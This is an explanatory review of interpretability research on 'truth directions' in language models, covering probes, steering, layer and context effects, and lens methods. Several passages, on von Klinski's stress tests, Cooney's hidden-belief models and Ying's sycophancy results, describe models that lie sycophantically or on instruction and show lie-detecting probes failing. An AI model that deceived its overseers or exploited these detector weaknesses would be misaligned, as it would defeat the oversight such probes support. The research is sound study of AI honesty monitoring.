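These five directions may represent agreement rather than truth. The training only rewarded changes to the words "Yes" and "No", and the researchers added vectors only for false statements and removed them only for true ones. A direction that controls whether the model says "Yes" to any statement would score 100% on this test. When Yu and colleagues let the models use any word, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions aren't tied to two English tokens, but this doesn't rule out agreement.

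Yu and colleagues also compared the cone vectors with the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the first cone vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, and the others had similarities around $10^{-9}$. They interpret this as evidence of extra, independent structure, but the $10^{-9}$ values probably result from the way the method built the vectors. Those values are zero up to rounding error, whereas two random directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.01 or 0.02.

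### Why none of this is enough to show belief

Decoding shows that a linear probe can extract the labels from the activations. But the model might not use that information, and the probe might be relying on something that only correlates with truth in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on Llama 3.3 70B, much as in the earlier studies, with ordinary and negated statements about cities and translations. The probe still recognised correct answers when the context made wrong ones more probable, with an AUC of 0.98.

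They then told the model to put its answers in square brackets and compared correct answers in round brackets with wrong answers in square ones. The AUC fell to 0.07, so the probe almost always scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction higher. A new probe scored 1.00 on the same test after being trained on chat-formatted data that included questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly. The activations did contain the information needed to recognise correct answers, but the original training data had produced a direction that mixed correctness with instruction-following.

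If a probe transfers across datasets, that rules out explanations that apply to only one of them, but the probe may still track a feature they all share, such as being widely believed. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this problem comes with any labelled data. We want to use probes on statements whose truth we don't know, but we can only train and check them on statements whose truth we do know. Later studies found that directions can also change with the layer, the task and the context.

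**Intervention** shows that changing the activations along a direction changes the output. Of the three, only intervention gives evidence about what the model uses. But the likely-text direction also changed the answers, and Marks and Tegmark measured the effect on only one question, whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE.

A belief would normally affect more than that. Someone who believed that Chicago is in Canada would probably also expect to pay in Canadian dollars there. To test for this, a researcher could steer the model to accept the statement and then ask about Chicago's currency. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, also uses a model's outputs to measure its beliefs, by checking whether its answers to related questions are consistent.

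A probe's output also doesn't measure how confident the model is. A CCS probe that gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 has a loss of 0.16. Changing these outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001, even if the model is unsure.

Levinstein and Herrmann think that language models could have beliefs and that whether they do is largely an empirical question. In the most direct test so far, *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs in their written reasoning. Probes that detected lies well in models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

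## How truth directions change with layer, task, wording and context

Marks and Tegmark took their directions from one layer of each model, and Bürger and colleagues worked mainly at layer 12. But every layer and token position has its own set of vectors, so a direction fitted to one set may fail on another. It can also fail at the same layer and position when the task, the wording or the preceding text changes. Researchers disagree about whether any truth direction is universal, partly because they have tested different things.

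### Layers and negation

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For simple statements about cities, the probes from early layers pointed in different directions from one another and those from late layers were more alike, with an abrupt change in the middle layers.

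To explain why early probes ranked negated statements backwards, they measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ | General direction $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | Smaller than $t_G$ and falling | Larger than $t_P$ |

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements tends to work on negated ones only when $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If the shares in the table roughly track the squared lengths, such a probe would rank negated statements backwards at layer 7, at random at layer 12 and correctly at layer 16. The actual probes, which used logistic regression, showed much the same pattern. Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues' two-direction structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

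The choice of layer also matters for the claim that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
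| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, although 0.5 is a low threshold. But Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. A later layer might have succeeded on more topics.

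### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. Some of their factual statements required counting, such as the true statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Their arithmetic statements had one to three operations, as in "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

Probes for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts were almost perfect by the middle layers, but probes for arithmetic worked well only in much later layers. On lists of cities, a probe trained on the same task had an AUC near 1.0 with two cities but only about 0.75 with five. Most of the drop occurred between two and three cities. With two, the model only has to check that both are in the country, which requires no real counting.

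Probes transferred even less well to harder versions. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of about 0.6 on five-city lists, and one trained on two-operation sums had an AUC of about 0.65 on three-operation sums.

These failures may reflect the limits of the models' abilities more than how they represent truth. If a model hasn't counted the German cities by the end of the sentence, it has no answer to encode. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the models' own accuracy to future work, so we can't tell from their results whether the answer was missing or was present but unreadable by a linear probe.

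### Instructions

In another experiment, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on these prompts had low cosine similarity to probes trained on bare statements. Probes trained with different wordings of the instruction to judge the statement were much more similar to one another.

In the Llama models, the instruction made probes trained on arithmetic work almost perfectly on simple facts, though they still failed on counting. In the Gemma models, it mainly helped probes trained on counting transfer to simple facts.

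Adding "Answer:" also changes the token the vector is taken from, which could change the direction. To check this, the researchers replaced the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright." and kept "Answer:" at the end. Truth then became readable at about the same layers as with no instruction. The instruction "Read the following sentence." shifted the layers but didn't produce the same improvement in transfer. So asking the model to judge the statement had an effect of its own.

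### Context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how relevant background text changes a truth vector. They used four instruction-tuned models and eight sets of claims, including fact-checks, claims about films and legal questions. For each claim, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, with and without the background text. They recorded the activation just before the answer and subtracted the one for the false answer from the one for the true answer:

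$$v = a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{false}}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\frac{v_{\text{context}} \cdot v_{\text{no context}}}{\lVert v_{\text{context}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{no context}}\rVert}$$

An angle $\theta$ of 0° means the context didn't change the vector's direction, and 90° means the two vectors are perpendicular. In all four models, the average angle started near 90°, fell sharply, and then levelled off or rose again, but it never reached zero.

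| Model | Angle starts to fall around layer | Smallest angle around layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B | 14–16 | 20–25 |

The clearest effect came from context that contradicted what the models had learned. In Llama's final layer, this context turned the vector 13° to 22° further than irrelevant text did, depending on the kind of irrelevant text. In Mistral, the difference was 12° to 17°.

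Context also tended to increase the distance between the true and false activations, though not in every model and dataset. The largest average ratio in the final layer was 1.34. The paper's formula uses squared distances, so the distance itself grew by only about 16%.

The angles are hard to interpret because $v$ contains more than truth. The two answers also differ in whether the model was told to support the claim or refute it, with or without context. Suppose the truth part of $v$ and the instruction part are perpendicular and equally long. If context rotated the truth part by 90° and left the instruction part unchanged, the cosine between $v$ with context and $v$ without it would be $1/2$, an angle of 60°. The convergence in the middle layers could therefore come partly from the shared instruction part.

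### Wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether true and false statements stay separable when their form changes but their meaning doesn't. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value. The study covered ten models and four datasets.

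Unlike the transfer experiments above, this experiment retrained the probes on each altered version. A poor score therefore means the altered activations are harder to separate, even for a probe trained on them.

To measure how unusual a text is for a model, the researchers used perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true–false statements, but their AUC fell as perplexity rose. When researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true, the AUC of its answers also fell as perplexity rose, so the problem isn't confined to probes. Translating the statements reduced the AUC without measurably raising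 perplexity.

Typos may reduce separability partly by making names unrecognisable. If a model can't tell that a misspelt word is "Sevastopol", it can't judge a claim about where Sevastopol is, however well it represents truth. Haller and colleagues found that separability fell at nearly the same rate on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, but this doesn't show that the model could still recognise the altered names.

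Negation did not hurt the performance of the non-linear probes after retraining. This fits the results on layers, where true and false negated statements can be separable even when a probe trained on affirmative statements labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

Haller and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-70B was the least robust model, with a standardised slope of −1.53 between perplexity and AUC, compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. Bao and colleagues found that truth directions are more consistent in the 70B models, but the two results may not conflict, because Bao and colleagues tested transfer across negation, while Haller and colleagues tested separability after retraining. The slopes are hard to compare. With one predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1, so these slopes must be scaled in some other way.

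### Transfer between question-answering tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim against a universal direction. Its probes predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. The seven datasets cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and another language model judged the answers. The main results come from the token that ends the answer, at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

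Probes transferred well among three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). Most other pairs transferred poorly, especially those involving biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets didn't solve the problem for the seventh, and neither did using a non-linear probe. The most cautious method of setting the threshold for an unseen task cut false acceptances to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

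The word "orthogonal" in the title of Azizian and colleagues' paper overstates how close to orthogonal the probes are. They call probes nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which is far above the 0.01 or 0.02 typical of random directions, so some of these probes may have a lot in common.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines between correctness directions from science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. Across five models, no pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

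Bao and colleagues found better transfer when they trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on question answering. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered each of a set of TriviaQA questions 20 times, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, of which 64% were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. This transfer is useful, but the probe is far from reliable at detecting errors.

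### When cosine similarity misleads

Two probes can give highly correlated scores even when their cosine similarity is low. Suppose activations have two independent entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The probe directions $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ are almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.92. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because nearly all the variation in both comes from the first entry.

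Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In their experiments, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly expected, because $\cos_\Sigma$ is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data well, a probe with similar scores will too. But the result shows that near-zero cosines, like those in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, are weak evidence that models represent truth separately for each task.

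### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues propose that there are both general and specific truth directions, with some working across many domains, some in only a few and some in just one. In their main experiments, they used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and averaged the activations over the tokens of the model's response.

The statements were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five types transferred well to the others. The wording may partly explain this. For every type except ethics, a language model wrote the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so the word "not" could be a clue to falsehood in several types.

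Transfer to sycophantic lying failed almost completely, with an AUC of about 0.55. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked each one again after a supposed expert stated a preferred answer. The model switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. They compared these cases with ones where the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

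The probes did about as badly when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In those cases the switched answers were false as well as insincere, so the use of honesty rather than truth as the label doesn't fully explain the failure.

Probes also failed when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled true statements as lies, because telling the truth broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have had an AUC of 0 on these reversed labels. The probes' AUC was again about 0.55, so they were hardly tracking literal truth either.

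The failure on sycophancy was less severe before chat training. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, which could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

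A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But there is another explanation. Suppose that activations have two entries and the model uses a different one for each domain:

| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| Sycophancy | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, -1)$ |

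A probe trained on facts has the direction $(1, 0)$ and gives every sycophancy example a score of 0. A probe trained on both has the direction $(1, 1)$, which gives 1 for true and −1 for false in both domains, even though the model has two unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training one probe on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than using a separate probe for each dataset.

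Steering gives some evidence about which directions the model uses. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering Llama-8B along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along a general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 makes the correct answer only about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. They acknowledge that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output.

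### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes discussed so far sort statements into two groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue for a third. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" uses invented names, so it is neither true nor false, but a two-way probe has to classify it as one or the other. They add that ordinary labels can misrepresent a model's knowledge. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for treating it as false.

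They also reject the assumption that the signal must be at the last token. Their method treats a statement as a set of token vectors and looks for the few informative ones, concentrating on the part that determines whether the claim is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It trains one probe to separate true statements from the rest, a second to do the same for false statements and a third for statements that are neither, then converts the three scores into probabilities.

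From tests on 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood are not mirror images and that "neither" has its own signal. The directions of the three probes alone wouldn't establish the first claim, because the "neither" group can tilt the directions for true and false even when those two groups are exact opposites. For example, if true statements are at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and "neither" ones at $(0, 1)$, subtracting the average of the other two groups from each gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for true and $(-1.5, -0.5)$ for false. The cosine between these two directions is −0.8 instead of −1.

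The "neither" signal might also just reflect unfamiliar names. Dies and colleagues examined this in the revised version of their *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* by adding statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In activation space, statements with invented names were fairly close to ordinary factual ones and the fictional statements were further away, so "neither" doesn't behave like a single category.

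They then retrained the probe with one of the two groups relabelled as true and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer accepted. The figures are percentages of all the true test statements, combined across 16 models:

| Topic | Invented names relabelled | Fiction relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Medical uses | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Word definitions | 32.7 | 4.1 |

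For word definitions, the probe stopped accepting almost half of the true statements it originally accepted. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's familiarity with the content. But every topic had more statements with invented names than fictional ones, so relabelling the invented-name statements was a bigger change. The model stayed the same, so these figures measure how easily the probe's boundary moves rather than a change in what the model believes.

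A separate prompting experiment did change the model's input. It put 100 statements from one group before a true statement and asked the model to judge the true one. After statements about invented cities, the models stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements about cities, compared with 26.1% after statements about fictional cities. They had accepted only about 61% to begin with, so the invented cities reversed more than half of those judgments.

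### Which disagreements remain

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured:

| Work | Layer | Position | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Every layer | Last token | Whether the statement is true |
| Bao and colleagues | One chosen for each model | Last token | Whether a statement or answer is correct |
| Azizian and colleagues, main results | Last | End of the answer | Whether the model's own answer is correct |
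| Ying and colleagues, main results | 33 of 80 | Average over the response | Truth, or honesty in the lying tests |

Layer choice explains much of the dispute about negation, but not the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found, because their results were similar three-quarters of the way through the model. The choice of tasks matters more for that result. Bao and colleagues' successful transfer to TriviaQA is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' finding that general-knowledge datasets transfer to one another. Poulis and colleagues also found little transfer between facts and arithmetic unless they asked the model to judge the statement.

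It's unclear whether more capable models have more unified truth directions. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but Ying and colleagues found that even in a 70B model, probes missed sycophantic lies.

Researchers also haven't settled whether a probe that works in every domain detects one feature that the model uses in all of them or combines several separate ones. Accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities, as the two-domain example shows. A better test would be to change the activations along a direction found in one domain and see whether the model's answers change in the others too.

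## The unembedding matrix, and why truth is not the same as the answer "true"

The last step in a language model turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When a prompt asks whether a statement is true, the scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE" decide the answer. Calculating the difference between them shows that every model has an exact direction for answering "TRUE", whether or not it also has a direction for truth.

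### The answer direction

Suppose a prompt ends with "This statement is:", and that "TRUE" and "FALSE" are single tokens. Let $h$ be the activation at the last position after the last layer, and let $u_T$ and $u_F$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix $U$ for the two tokens. Their logits are

$$z_T = u_T \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h), \qquad z_F = u_F \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

Softmax divides $e^{z_T}$ and $e^{z_F}$ by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is therefore

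$$\log\frac{p_T}{p_F} = z_T - z_F = (u_T - u_F)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

The answer direction is $r = u_T - u_F$. The model gives "TRUE" a higher probability than "FALSE" whenever the dot product with $r$ is positive, so $r$ works as an untrained linear probe with a threshold of 0.

Normalisation hardly complicates this. In LLaMA models, $\mathrm{norm}(h)$ is $(g \odot h)/\mathrm{rms}(h)$, where $g$ holds the learned factors, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and rms is the root mean square. Moving $g$ to the other vector gives

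$$\log\frac{p_T}{p_F} = \frac{(g \odot r)\cdot h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the preferred answer depends only on the sign of $(g \odot r)\cdot h$.

This derivation does not depend on what the model has learned. Even a model with random weights has an answer direction, though its answers are meaningless. Finding a direction in the final activations that separates prompts answered "TRUE" from prompts answered "FALSE" therefore confirms the arithmetic of the last step, but is no evidence that the model represents truth.

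Other pairs of words, such as "Yes" and "No", have their own answer directions. If a researcher sums the probabilities of several spellings of "true", the log-odds are no longer exactly linear in $\mathrm{norm}(h)$.

### When the model has to answer wrongly

The model's answer usually matches its best guess about whether the statement is true, so a truth direction is hard to tell apart from the answer direction. Researchers can distinguish the two with prompts that ask for a wrong answer.

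As an example with invented numbers, suppose the final activation has three entries. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 if the prompt asks for the right answer and −1 if it asks for the wrong one. The third is the product of the first two, which determines the answer the prompt calls for. Let $u_T = (0, 0, 1)$ and $u_F = (0, 0, -1)$, so that $r = (0, 0, 2)$, and let the truth direction be $\theta = (1, 0, 0)$. Every activation has a root mean square of 1, so with $g = (1, 1, 1)$ normalisation changes nothing.

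| Statement | Prompt asks for | Activation | Score along $\theta$ | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States. | Right answer | $(1, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | TRUE |
| Chicago is in Canada. | Right answer | $(-1, 1, -1)$ | −1 | −2 | FALSE |
| Chicago is in the United States. | Wrong answer | $(1, -1, -1)$ | 1 | −2 | FALSE |
| Chicago is in Canada. | Wrong answer | $(-1, -1, 1)$ | −1 | 2 | TRUE |

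In the last row, the model gives "TRUE" about 7.4 times the probability of "FALSE", but the statement still scores as false along the truth direction. Across the four rows, the two scores are uncorrelated.

A researcher couldn't discover this from the first two rows alone. The difference between their activations is $(2, 0, 2)$, which mixes truth and answer equally, and a probe with that direction gives both of the other rows a score of 0. Training on all four rows gives $(2, 0, 0)$, which depends only on truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that ranked wrong answers above correct ones when the wrong answers followed an instruction about brackets, which suggests that real probes can fail in a similar way.

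Steering can also distinguish the two directions. At a middle layer, before the model has computed the product, the activation for the false statement would be $(-1, 1, 0)$ or $(-1, -1, 0)$, depending on the instruction. Adding $(2, 0, 0)$ changes the first entry to 1, so the model answers "TRUE" if the prompt asks for the right answer and "FALSE" if it asks for the wrong one. Adding a multiple of $r$ pushes the model towards "TRUE" under either instruction. Marks and Tegmark, and Yu and colleagues, steered models that were supposed to answer correctly, so their experiments couldn't distinguish the directions. A simple test would be to repeat those experiments with the instruction reversed.

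### Equal length, different coordinates

In LLaMA-2-13B, $r$ has as many entries as a truth direction from layer 15, but that alone doesn't make their dot product meaningful. One could also compute the dot product of a city's latitude and longitude with a person's height and weight.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a token's embedding is one of the terms in the sum that reaches the unembedding matrix $U$. It contributes $u_v \cdot E[t]$ to the logit of token $v$, up to normalisation. Elhage and colleagues explain that a model can use this direct path to learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

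But the layers in between also read the vector, remove parts of it and write new parts along other directions. A direction at layer 15 can affect the answer directly, through its dot product with $g \odot r$, and indirectly, through what the next 25 layers compute from it. In the three-number example, $\theta \cdot r = 0$, so the direct effect is zero, but changing the truth entry at the middle layer reverses the answer.

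Some models use one matrix for both $E$ and $U$, which is called weight tying. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2017), Press and Wolf recommended tying because it made models smaller and improved their predictions. They also found that a tied matrix develops more like an untied model's output matrix than its input matrix.

Guha compared each token's row in $E$ with its row in $U$ for several untied models and found that the two are largely orthogonal. This may be because a large $u_t \cdot E[t]$ would make every token raise its own probability of coming next through the direct path, and words rarely repeat immediately. In a tied model, that dot product is $\lVert E[t] \rVert^2$, which is always positive, so later layers have to counteract a built-in tendency to repeat. Tying also makes the direct path symmetric, so "Barack" raises the score of "Obama" exactly as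 much as "Obama" raises the score of "Barack", although only the first order is common.

Guha's measure of similarity between unrelated tokens, the mean cosine between pairs of token embeddings plus two standard deviations, also differs between tied and untied models:

| Model | Tied? | Similarity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 0.294 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.075 |
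| Qwen 2.5 3B | Yes | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | 0.090 |
| GPT OSS 20B | No | 0.281 |

Tying isn't the whole explanation. The last two models don't fit the pattern, and the tied Llama and Qwen models are also the smaller ones. Guha doesn't settle on a cause.

The difference between the input rows for "true" and "false" is therefore the answer direction in a tied model, but may be largely unrelated to it in an untied one. We can't locate a truth direction from either fact.

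Park, Choe and Veitch propose a way to convert between output vectors (the rows of $U$) and context vectors, which a model computes just before scoring the next word. In their account, a concept such as English versus French has a measuring direction among the rows of $U$ and a steering direction among the context vectors, which is used to change the concept. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the rows of $U$, the measuring direction $r$ corresponds to the steering direction $C^{-1}r$. Adding $r$ to a context vector would also change the log-odds for any other concept whose measuring direction $q$ has a non-zero dot product with $r$. Adding $C^{-1}r$ changes those log-odds by $q^\top C^{-1} r$, which should be close to zero for unrelated concepts. This is useful for steering a model from one word to another. Applied to "TRUE" and "FALSE", it gives a better way to change the model's answer,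 but may not change what the model represents as true.

### Reading intermediate activations as words

To see what an activation in a middle layer encodes, researchers often translate it into words. Three common methods, called lenses, have the same form:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)\big)$$

These methods replace the remaining layers with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, then use the model's own unembedding step. They differ in how they choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$.

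The **logit lens**, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers by setting $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the token "Cape", probably from "Cape Town", ranks eighth at layer 39. "South" moves into first place at layer 42, and the model then writes "South Africa".

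They then edited the model's weights at layer 17 to make it give the false answer "Germany". "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, 15 layers before any sign of the true answer in the unedited model. The logit lens showed only which word was coming and when, so a reader who didn't know where Musk was born couldn't have told from the top word which answer was false.

The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. This assumption works reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones. In a tied model, the lens usually returns the input token at layer 0, for the reason given above. At the word "true" in "It is not true that Paris is in Japan", the top word would be "true", which only repeats the input.

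Dar and colleagues apply the same idea to weights instead of activations. An MLP adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the residual stream, and multiplying one of these vectors by the embedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. For an attention head, they multiply the head's weights by the embedding matrix on both sides to get a table with a row and a column for every token, showing how attending to one token changes the scores of the others. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the words that best matched the changes in its weights expressed praise and criticism.

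They also used their method to translate the weights of a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, through the vocabulary, into a second model that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy on film reviews without further training.

The method needs a linear output step, which GPT-2 has but BERT doesn't. It leaves out biases and normalisation, on the grounds that normalisation changes only a vector's length, although the learned factors can also change its direction. For example, $g = (1, 3)$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 3)$. To translate back from the vocabulary, the researchers used the transpose of the embedding matrix because an exact inverse worked poorly once they kept only the highest-scoring tokens. A researcher could project a truth direction in the same way, but the resulting list of words would depend on these choices.

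**The tuned lens** trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the output best of the three, but it can show the final answer in place of an intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first. In early layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

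This could mislead someone looking for truth. Suppose a tuned lens is trained on prompts that nearly always ask for right answers. Applied to the middle-layer activation $(-1, -1, 0)$ in the three-number example, it could use the truth entry to predict the model's answer and return "FALSE". That would be correct about the statement but wrong about the model's eventual answer, and the link between the two would come from the lens's training.

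### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and the one they use records how much each entry of the final activation changes when each entry of an earlier activation changes slightly. They average it over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

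Here $t$ is the position of the small change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The lens sets $A_\ell = J_\ell$ and $b_\ell = 0$. To compute $J_\ell$, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and worked backwards from each entry of the final activation. For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer added noise. The lens beat the other lenses even when computed from as few as ten sequences.

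For each token, the matching row of $UJ_\ell$ is a direction that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. On the Mars prompt, the readouts went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but until about 58% of the way through the model it gave fragments such as "valea". The Jacobian lens was better at finding intermediate words on all six sets of prompts Gurnee and colleagues tried, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens.

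The words it finds describe only a small part of an activation. At any one position, the directions for about 25 tokens were active above chance, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In the first third of the model, the readouts were mostly noise.

That small part had a large effect on what the model reported. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a part they could build from a few of these token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, and while it did so, they swapped in one part of another item's vector. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the first part, compared with 5% when they used the remainder.

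An outside researcher who reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation found the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but made several criticisms. The averaging is crude, so the lens will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and interventions magnify these errors. A version of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens. In experiments with long responses, removing the direction for a word may simply stop the model from writing that word, which then changes everything it writes afterwards. The reviewer recommended the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

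The last of these problems matters most for truth. If removing the direction for "false" changes a model's answer about whether a statement is true, the model may just have lost the ability to output that word.

### When a truth direction has no clear word

If a lens applied to a truth direction produces no recognisable word, that is weak evidence against the direction. At most a tenth of an activation's variance is in the readable part, so most of what the activation encodes would also produce no recognisable word. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that their lens can identify only concepts with single-token names.

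Averaging can hide a truth direction even when it decides every answer. In the three-number example, write $\tau$ for the truth entry and $i$ for the instruction entry. The log-odds are $2\tau i$, so their derivative with respect to $\tau$ is $2i$. If a share $q$ of the prompts ask for the right answer, the average derivative is

$$2q - 2(1-q) = 2(2q - 1)$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is 1.6, and the lens connects the truth entry with the word "TRUE". With $q = 0.5$ it is 0, and the lens shows no connection. Ordinary text rarely includes a verdict on the previous sentence, which is another reason the average effect of a real truth direction on the word "true" could be small.

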